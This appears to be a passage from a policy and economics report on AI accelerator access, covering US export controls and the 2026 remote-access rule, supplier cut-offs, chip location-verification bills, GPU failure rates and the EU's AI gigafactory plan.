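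Both sponsors benefit if companies believe their competitors are moving AI in-house, and they chose what to ask and publish. "At least some" includes companies that moved one small project and left everything else in the cloud. A private cloud may run on rented hardware, so Wakefield's figure doesn't show how many companies own theirs. Plans are even weaker evidence than past moves, because many are never carried out. More than half of Omdia's respondents said at most one in five of their AI trials reached production.

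Hardware on companies' own premises accounted for only 15.9% of the world's spending on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025, according to figures from the research company IDC cited in *From Overloaded to Guaranteed*. This is consistent with the surveys, because a few cloud companies spend so much that thousands of organisations could each own a server and still make up a small share of the total.

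## How do export controls decide who can buy or rent accelerators?

US export controls barely affect an American or German company that wants eight B200s. A Malaysian company has needed a US licence to import them since November 19, 2026. A Chinese company cannot normally buy them, though it can still rent a few hundred abroad. The controls depend on where a buyer's ultimate parent company is based as well as where the chips go, so they can also restrict European companies with Chinese owners.

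### Why one government can decide

An export control requires a licence before goods or technology go to certain countries or users. Export controls work for accelerators because few companies can make the leading ones. NVIDIA designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply almost all the high-bandwidth memory.

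The United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, according to a January 2026 proclamation in the Federal Register. Its power over chip sales comes from the American software and equipment that foreign factories use. The US claims legal control over advanced chips made with this technology, so a B200 shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia needs an American licence.

### US policy from 2022 to early 2026

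In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that controls aimed only at the Chinese military would have failed, because China deliberately shares commercial AI technology with its armed forces. The first limits depended partly on how fast chips exchange data, so NVIDIA sold China versions with slower connections, such as the H800s that DeepSeek used. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* lists this focus on connection speed as one of the rule's mistakes. BIS tightened the limits in 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, and in December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.

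In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, it would have stopped even approved cloud companies from placing more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside a list of allied countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it also relaxed controls on sales to China when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips, including the H200.

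The January rule measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A B200 does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 36,000. BIS reviews licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 GB a second, while the B200 exceeds both. Licences come with conditions, including independent testing in the United States.

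### What the November 2026 rule controls

Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy a B200 could legally rent thousands of them in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) limits such rentals by controlling the chips that go into the data centre.

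A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking. The rule also covers indirect access, such as through a reseller. If a data centre takes on such customers after its chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence. BIS will decide each application on its merits.

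Computing power is significant above 12,000,000 TPP, which is about 333 B200s or 758 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share work and copy data as a unified whole. At the late-November price of $7.21 per GPU-hour, 333 B200s cost about $21 million a year to rent, so the limit doesn't affect a small company with a few servers. The deals that worried Washington were much larger:

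| Service or deal | Chips | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service, early 2025 | About 1,800 H800s | 2.4 |
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | About 7 |
| Tencent's contract with a Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | 45 |

The INF Tech and Tencent figures come from Noah Tan's 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. DeepSeek's service is included only to show the scale.

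It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all Chinese customers together. The rule's summary of the control refers to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". A cautious operator would apply the limit to the total it supplies to all companies from the listed countries.

The limit does not apply to computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

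The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sent there may end up somewhere else. The requirement excludes companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, provided the supplier reports the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says these reports are monthly. The requirement also covers transfers within the five countries, so a Malaysian owner may need a licence to sell a used server to a neighbour.

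Chip factories must also presume that certain advanced chips need a licence, and the rule gives designers based in restricted countries fewer ways to prove otherwise. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have an accelerator made in Taiwan.

### Which parts applied at once

News reports differ on when the rule took effect. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November 16, says it took effect immediately. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) says companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to get licences.

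The rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on November 19. Its 90-day delay applies only to data centres that were already providing significant computing power to the listed companies. A supplier with a pending sale to a Malaysian company doesn't get that delay, although chips already on their way may qualify for a separate 30-day exemption.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Licences for new shipments to data centres with significant Chinese or other listed customers; licences for the five countries; new checks at chip factories |
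| December 19, 2026 | The exemption for qualifying shipments already on their way ends |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
| February 17, 2027 | Data centres that already served such customers need a licence to continue |

A data centre that misses the February deadline may "face future export restrictions", which would make it harder to get more chips. BIS could change the rule in response to the public comments, but the comments don't suspend it.

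### The government's reasons and the critics' objections

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It argues that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help to develop weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. BIS (2026) says it wants the rules on remote access to match those on shipping chips. This argument is hard to fault if one accepts BIS's concerns, because a model trained on rented B200s in Johor is the same as one trained on smuggled B200s in Shanghai.

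The January decision to allow H200 sales is in tension with the new rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the sales give China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have, and that the conditions on them are difficult to enforce. But the two policies can work together. Noah Tan's article, written six months before the rule, points out that a licence to buy slightly older chips becomes a more useful bargaining tool if Chinese companies cannot rent the best ones abroad.

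Tan also sets out the case against such controls. China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing and could retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths after the United States extended its controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries. This risk is serious because the truce that followed was only temporary. Foreign data centres may switch to Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork, but that is less likely in the short term because Chinese suppliers have few chips to export. Washington may also lose a source of intelligence if Chinese developers stop renting from American cloud companies, though outsiders can't judge how useful that source is.

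Lawyers object instead to the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". A data centre that relied on BIS's position since 2009 could now face questions about contracts it believed were lawful.

BIS also said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This matters because BIS has to interpret the rule and handle the applications.

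### Why the rule is hard to enforce

A data centre can check the company that signs its contract, but a shell company can hide who owns the customer. Chinese users can also disguise where they are connecting from. BIS has few investigators, and the US Government Accountability Office found that it was already struggling to check physical exports. Cloud companies will have to do most of the checking. Most say they do not monitor what customers run, so they may not notice if a customer moves its GPUs from work on a recommender system to training a language model.

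One export-control investigation has already taken years. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. It asked NVIDIA for sales records in May 2025, and NVIDIA stopped selling to the company the next month. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. By then, Megaspeed had reportedly agreed to deals with NVIDIA worth $12 billion.

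A customer could also divide its work by renting 300 B200s from each of ten unconnected companies, which would give it 3,000 chips without exceeding the limit at any one data centre. It would struggle to train a large model this way, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly over long distances. But inference is easy to divide because each request is separate. Even at a single site, the 41 eight-GPU servers that fit under the limit could process about 1.4 trillion tokens a month with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the throughput used earlier for the reference server. The rule therefore restricts training much more than inference, although BIS gives both as reasons for it.

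Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a bill, passed by the House of Representatives in January 2026, that would let BIS regulate remote access directly. Other Senate proposals would have the Commerce Department track chips and let Congress review licences for sales to China.

### What four buyers can do

The table assumes that each buyer wants data-centre accelerators for ordinary business use and has no sanctions against it.

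| Buyer | Buy for use at home | Rent at home | Rent abroad | Delay or extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firm | Yes | Yes | Yes | None from the controls |
| German firm | Yes | Yes | Yes | A licence for its own chips in the five countries |
| Malaysian firm | With a licence | Yes, if capacity is available | Yes | Possibly months of waiting |
| Chinese firm | H200-class chips with a licence; normally no B200s | Yes, mainly Chinese or older NVIDIA chips | Below the limit; above it, the data centre needs a licence | A 25% charge on legal H200s; several times the US price for smuggled servers |

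**The US firm** needs no export licence to buy chips at home, because a domestic sale isn't an export. It can also send its own servers to Singapore or Brazil under the exclusion. But if it runs a data centre abroad, the limit on Chinese customers still applies.

A German firm can buy a B200 server for its own office at the market price without a licence. It needs a licence to install the same server in Singapore, while an American competitor does not. The formal end of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule matters more to companies in Poland, which the rule had left off its list of favoured allies.

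A European firm's ownership can affect whether it may buy or rent accelerators. Volvo Cars has its headquarters in Sweden, but its majority owner is the Chinese company Geely. As the rule is worded, Volvo would count as a Chinese customer wherever it rented. It would also need a licence to buy the chips in Europe, because BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement applies to Chinese-owned companies in every country outside the United States, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

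The controls affect the Malaysian firm even if it has no connection to China. US rules normally allow officials 90 days to decide a licence application, but they can pause the count while they wait for information. If the firm rents eight B200s for three months while it waits, it pays about $126,000 at the November price, which is $30,000 more than owning the reference server would have cost over that period. It can probably rent sooner from an American cloud company's Malaysian data centre, because that company can keep importing chips under the exclusion.

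Some details were still unsettled in late November. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the Malaysian government had asked Washington how the licences would work and what the rule meant for data centres that serve other companies. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has told operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that his government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects.

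Malaysia may also add its own checks. A week before the US rule took effect, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the government was considering a law to monitor how data centres use high-performance chips. The government has since been preparing an advisory about companies on US blacklists. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix had run NVIDIA chips in Johor for Alibaba.

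A data-centre company that rented mainly to Chinese customers faces a bigger problem than the Malaysian firm that only wants to run a model. Many Chinese customers had reserved capacity for five to seven years. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion in data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, but lenders are now reassessing projects that depend on Chinese demand, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026).

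**The Chinese firm** can rent up to the limit in Malaysia or Japan if it finds a data centre willing to do the paperwork. The new rule doesn't seem to stop it from renting in the United States either, because a chip that stays in the country isn't exported. Noah Tan thinks Chinese companies have preferred to rent in other countries because US agencies can collect information more easily inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict rentals in both places.

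The best accelerator that buyers restricted by the export controls can legally get is an H200. It reads memory at 60% of a B200's speed and does arithmetic at about 44% of its speed. The US government charges a 25% tariff when the chips pass through the country for testing. On the black market, a B300 server can cost five to six times the US price.

### Chinese accelerators and Beijing's own limits

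The best-documented Chinese accelerator is Huawei's Ascend 910C. In June 2025 Huawei reported that each chip in a 384-chip system running DeepSeek-R1 could process 6,688 input tokens a second or generate 1,943 output tokens a second. Each H100 in the LMSYS test of a DeepSeek model processed about 6,540 and generated about 2,790. By these figures, the 910C processes prompts about as fast as an H100 and generates answers at about 70% of its speed. The comparison is rough because Huawei measured its own product and the two tests used different prompts and software. The H100 is a generation older than the B200.

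Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, which uses more electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that its 384-chip system did 1.7 times as much arithmetic as NVIDIA's 72-GPU Blackwell rack but drew almost four times the power. A Chinese buyer with cheap electricity can accept that because power is a small part of the cost.

Supply is the bigger problem. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. It can still make 7-nanometre chips with older equipment, as Huawei's 2023 phone showed, but more slowly and with more waste. The 2024 controls also cut off most foreign high-bandwidth memory. A senior US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. That would be less than 4% of the 16.3 million AI chips that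 JPMorgan expected makers to ship worldwide that year. Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, add to the supply but rely on mostly the same factories.

China also restricts purchases. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop buying an NVIDIA chip designed for the Chinese market. Noah Tan reports that the government has since required technology companies to use more domestic chips, and that it was unenthusiastic about the American offer of H200s. A Chinese firm may therefore be unable to take delivery even with a US licence. The policy guarantees customers for Huawei while its chips are behind, which helps it improve them, but leaves Chinese AI companies short of computing power today.

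A company that only needs inference has an easier choice than one that trains large models. It can run an open-weight Chinese model on domestic chips, rent a few hundred B200s abroad, or pay a Chinese provider by the token and let the provider find the chips.

### What the controls do to everyone else's prices

Chips that Chinese companies cannot rent become available to others. SemiAnalysis attributed 300 megawatts of new supply to the November rule, enough for about 150,000 GB300s at roughly 2 kilowatts per GPU. That is less than 8% of the new supply it listed for 2027, so the rule can explain only a small part of the fall in rents.

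The effect may be different in Malaysia. Data centres that lose Chinese tenants will look for new ones, which should lower rents. But the licence requirement slows the arrival of new chips for everyone except American companies, so local rents could fall in 2027 and rise again as the existing chips age.

The chip tariff has affected American buyers less than they might expect from its 25% rate. As announced in January 2026, it covered narrow performance bands that include the H200 but not the B200, and it exempted chips for uses such as US data centres, research and start-ups. A broader tariff that added 25% to the price of the whole $650,000 reference server would raise the cost of owning it from $5.51 to about $6.41 per GPU-hour. Renting at $7.21 per GPU-hour would then be cheaper unless the organisation needed the GPUs at least 89% of the time.

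Small buyers also wait behind large ones, which reserve memory and GPUs years ahead. Export licences add to this disadvantage because much of the work of getting one is the same for one server as for a hundred. If a Malaysian firm spent $20,000 on lawyers to import a single B200 server, that would add 7 cents to the cost of every GPU-hour over four years. For a cloud company that imported a hundred servers under the same licence, it would add less than a tenth of a cent.

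## Does owning the hardware protect against being cut off?

Owning the hardware protects well against a sudden cut-off, because an owned server keeps running when a provider closes an account. It protects less well against a long cut-off, because the owner still needs repairs, software updates, new models and eventually new chips. If all supply stopped, a single server would probably have its first GPU fault within one to three years, while a pool of twenty servers could keep working much longer.

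### When suppliers have withdrawn service

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. According to the article *Life under sanctions*, the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. But a Microsoft spokesperson mentioned the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both accounts can be true if Khan lost his account while the rest of the court kept theirs, but they don't establish who disconnected him.

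Two months later, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, a Russian-backed oil refiner in India, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, complaining that it had lost access to its own data and tools despite "fully paid-up licences", according to PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reported that the services were back within days. The court considered the immediate problem solved and told Microsoft to address any further concerns, according to ThePrint. An American company had applied European sanctions to an Indian customer, so a business that checks only its own country's laws can miss this risk.

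Suppliers can also withdraw service when no sanctions require it. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the Guardian reported on the unit's surveillance of Palestinians. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers.

The same month, Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in regions it does not serve, such as China. The ban applies wherever the customer operates, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. As worded, the ban also seems to exclude Volvo Cars, which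 has a Chinese majority owner.

In November 2026 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said that limits on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite network for governments, were hampering drone defences. SpaceX denied slowing the network, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An accident can stop a service as abruptly as a political decision can. Around the same time, an outage disrupted Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and Copilot worldwide, forcing traders to do business by phone and fax. In February 2027 the new US licence rule starts to apply to existing customers, and some Chinese companies may then lose access to GPUs they rent abroad.

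Most of these cases involve email, office software or satellite links. Only Anthropic's ban was specifically about AI models, and none of the disputes involved a cloud company taking rented GPUs away from a paying customer. But the suppliers are technically able to cut off GPUs too, and the table shows what they could withdraw.

| Event | Closed model by API | Open-weight model on rented GPUs | Open-weight model on an owned server |
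|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier closes the account | Access stops at once, and there may be no other seller | Access stops at once, but the customer can move the model to another host | No effect |
| Maker withdraws the model | Access stops on the maker's chosen date | No effect | No effect |
| Supplier refuses to renew | Access stops when the contract ends | Access stops when the contract ends | No effect until the owner needs repairs or new hardware |
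| Chip maker stops updates and repairs | The provider has to cope | The cloud company has to cope | The server gradually becomes less reliable and secure |
| Power fails in the owner's building | The model keeps running elsewhere | The model keeps running elsewhere | The server stops, unless it has backup power |

A renter who uses an open-weight model can get much of an owner's protection by keeping a copy of the model and an account with a second host in another country. The renter also needs copies of any fine-tuning, prompts and stored documents, since Nayara's complaint was about data as well as software.

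### What an owner still depends on

**Drivers and firmware.** A GPU's owner can keep using the installed driver without the maker's permission. But NVIDIA supports even its long-term driver versions for only about three years, and new models often need new software. NVIDIA publishes the source code of part of its driver, so outsiders could fix some faults, but they could not replace the firmware (the low-level software on the chip) because the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. An owner without updates is also left with any security flaw found later, and should keep the server off the internet.

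**Licences.** NVIDIA AI Enterprise is a yearly subscription, so an owner who expects to be cut off should run the model on open-source software from the start. The Apache and MIT licences, which cover many open-weight models, do not expire, and a model's maker cannot delete copies already downloaded.

An owner can buy spare fans, disks and ordinary memory from many companies, but GPUs and the boards that connect them come from NVIDIA or its partners. A support contract is of little use if sanctions forbid the supplier to honour it.

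An owner who replaces the server in three to five years will face the same export controls and shortages as any other buyer. In the meantime, new open-weight models can make the existing server more useful, but only a few companies publish large ones, and they could stop.

Preparing for a cut-off costs little compared with buying the server. The owner can store tested copies of the driver, firmware, serving software and several models, then disconnect the server from the internet and check that everything still starts. The drives in Supermicro's ready-made B200 server could hold seven models the size of Kimi K3.

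### Chips that report their location

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would help show whether exported chips have ended up in China. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and it passed its committee in March 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). It was one of three chip bills that Congress considered adding to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to attach three chip bills. Congress had not released the final text by December 4, so the Act's location rules were likely to pass but were not yet law.

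Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version of the Chip Security Act in June that gives the Commerce Department several ways to check where a chip is. Inspectors could visit the data centre, or a trusted company could certify that it still controls the chips. The department could also require "ping-based" checks, which work roughly as follows:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
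2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is not in China, unless someone has extracted its key. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. The check gives only the chip's maximum distance from the server, but that is enough to show which chips need an inspection.

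Under Huizenga's text, the requirement would begin up to a year after the law took effect and would not apply to chips in the United States. It would cover exports and transfers within a foreign country, so a German company that sold a used B200 server to another German company might have to comply. A server on a closed network couldn't answer pings, so its owner would need inspections or another accepted method.

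A kill switch would let someone turn a chip off remotely, and geofencing would stop it working outside a permitted area. The text does not order the department to require either feature, but it does not forbid them, and it leaves the department's other export powers intact. An earlier draft seems to have prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, judging by the description in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

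The department would also have to study stronger protections and could require them later. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a self-described non-expert, calculates from the committee's version of the bill that these protections might not arrive until about four years after the law passes. Rehman also objects to the bill's "periodic" inspections, since a smuggler who knows the date can hide the evidence. This criticism is sound, and money may also limit inspections. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require about $12 million of spending through 2031, which would not pay for many inspectors.

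Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, told Reuters in 2025 that chips without a valid export licence should not be able to start up. According to Newsroom America, he said in November 2026 that he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring a licence to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip can connect. This would be a much bigger change for owners than location reporting, because a government that could refuse or withdraw the licence could stop a server on its owner's premises. Ownership would then lose its main advantage over renting.

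NVIDIA has publicly opposed remote shutdown. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because hackers could use them too. The company's position on location checks is less clear. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the proposed tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. NVIDIA did not answer MIT Technology Review's request to confirm his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based checks "technically feasible to develop" and says working prototypes exist on H100s.

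These statements partly concern different things, because a prototype can work before anyone has tested it on millions of chips. NVIDIA already sells a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could show customers which country their chips are in. The dispute is therefore more about whether owners can refuse location reporting than about whether GPUs are capable of it.

### How long an owned cluster would stay useful

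Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the best-known failure figures. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory, equivalent to faults in about 9% of the GPUs in a year. A restart or repair fixes some of these faults, so the table also shows a lower, assumed rate of 3%.

If f is the share of GPUs that fail each year and nobody can replace them, then

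chance that all eight GPUs still work after t years = (1 − f)⁸ᵗ

| | 9% fail each year | 3% fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| One server has all eight GPUs after one year | 47% | 78% |
| One server has all eight GPUs after four years | 5% | 38% |
| Working GPUs in a pool of 160 after four years | 110 | 142 |
| Working GPUs in a pool of 160 after eight years | 75 | 125 |

A single server is fragile because one GPU failure can remove more than an eighth of its capacity. Serving software normally splits a large model over two, four or eight GPUs, so a server with seven working GPUs may have to run as if it had four. Four B200s have 720 GB of memory, which is too little for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 4 bits but enough for Mistral's trillion-parameter model. The owner of twenty servers can move working GPUs between them, and would still have about nine complete servers after eight years at the higher failure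 rate. The eight-year figures are optimistic because old chips may fail more often than Meta's new ones did.

The model may become outdated before the hardware fails. In early December 2026, Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind the best closed models. A hardware owner who ran Ergo and could get no newer model would be about 18 months behind a year later. That would hardly matter for routine work, but in programming or computer security the owner would probably start to notice the gap within a year or two, and attackers would have the newer models.

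If chip supplies stopped but companies kept publishing weights, the same server could run better models for years. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models running on a single consumer card caught up with the frontier within about a year, which suggests how much better software and training can improve results on fixed hardware. The owner of a pool of servers with plenty of spares could therefore reasonably plan for four to eight years of routine work, and the owner of one server without spares for no more than one to three.

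### The EU's seven gigafactories

Governments are also paying for computing capacity that foreign cloud companies do not control. On July 30, 2026, the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. The EU and its member states would contribute about €10 billion, and the Commission hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Together the sites would more than double the computing power of the EU's 19 existing AI data centres.

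The plan's supporters want to reduce a dependence that another government could exploit. McNeil cites a Commission report that lists the EU's top five cloud providers, all American, and warns of "risks to service continuity". If Europe had large data centres of its own, hospitals and ministries could move essential work there after a cut-off. Governments could also more easily refuse a bad offer from a foreign provider.

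Critics reply that the data centres would still contain American chips. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, also points out that only about €1 billion of the money is committed. The first objection is right about new chips, but a US export ban would not stop a data centre that was already running, so Europe could spend the following years negotiating or finding other suppliers. A law that made GPUs check for an operating licence would remove most of that benefit.

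The €30 billion budget looks too small for seven sites with the latest chips. It works out to about €43,000 ($49,000) per chip for 700,000 chips, while the reference server costs about $81,000 per GPU. Even with the 15% discount assumed earlier for a large buyer, servers with 700,000 B200s would cost about €42 billion, excluding buildings and power connections. The EU would need much lower prices, cheaper chips or more private money to build all seven sites.

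Low utilisation is another risk. If a gigafactory's GPUs cost $3.89 an hour, the earlier estimate for a large cloud company, they are cheaper than renting at $7.21 only if customers need them more than 54% of the time. A long waiting list would not prove that the money was well spent, because researchers may queue for GPUs and still leave them partly idle, as they did at Princeton.

The plan also leaves less money for using AI. At €100,000 a person, €10 billion would employ 10,000 ten-person teams for a year, each like the one that introduced a health system's note-writing assistant. Europe needs to spend some money on hardware, because trained staff cannot use a service that has been withdrawn, but it also needs to spend some on staff, because a hospital cannot use extra GPUs unless someone connects them to its records.

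Keeping AI services running through a cutoff requires far fewer chips than the plan provides. Duke's health system processes about 40 billion tokens a month with its assistant, which would take about four reference servers at 30% utilisation. A thousand systems of that size would need 32,000 GPUs, about a third of one gigafactory. The main arguments for seven sites are therefore training large European models and gaining bargaining power. Private investors are also supposed to provide two thirds of the money and will want paying customers, so governments that expect priority in an emergency need to write that priority into the contracts.

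### What a public body gains over a domestic cloud company

A domestic cloud company can keep data under local law and, if it has no American owner or business, out of reach of the US CLOUD Act. It can also run open-weight models and keep more spare GPUs than a single ministry could afford. Public ownership adds protection mainly against the cloud company going bankrupt, being sold to a foreign buyer or putting another customer first.

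Staff at the International Criminal Court told the Associated Press that Khan's bank accounts in Britain, his home country, had been blocked after the US sanctions. A European cloud company that sells to Americans or relies on American software might likewise drop a customer under US sanctions. A body like the court therefore has a stronger reason to own its servers than a city council that fears only a price rise.

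A server that a public body owns and houses on its premises can keep working when a cut cable or a cyberattack breaks the outside connection. A domestic cloud company can match this only by installing a machine in the public body's building. Working without an outside connection matters to an emergency control room, but its staff also need a procedure that works without AI, because the server itself may fail.

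Contracts can cover part of the remaining risk. A public body can reserve capacity for emergencies and require the cloud company to hand over the servers if it goes bankrupt or changes owner. For most bodies, this will cost less than a full set of their own machines. A body that cannot go a few days without the model could keep a small server for essential work and rent the rest of its capacity within the country. One reference server costs $386,200 a year, and adding a second in another building, to protect against fire or a failed GPU, roughly doubles the cost.
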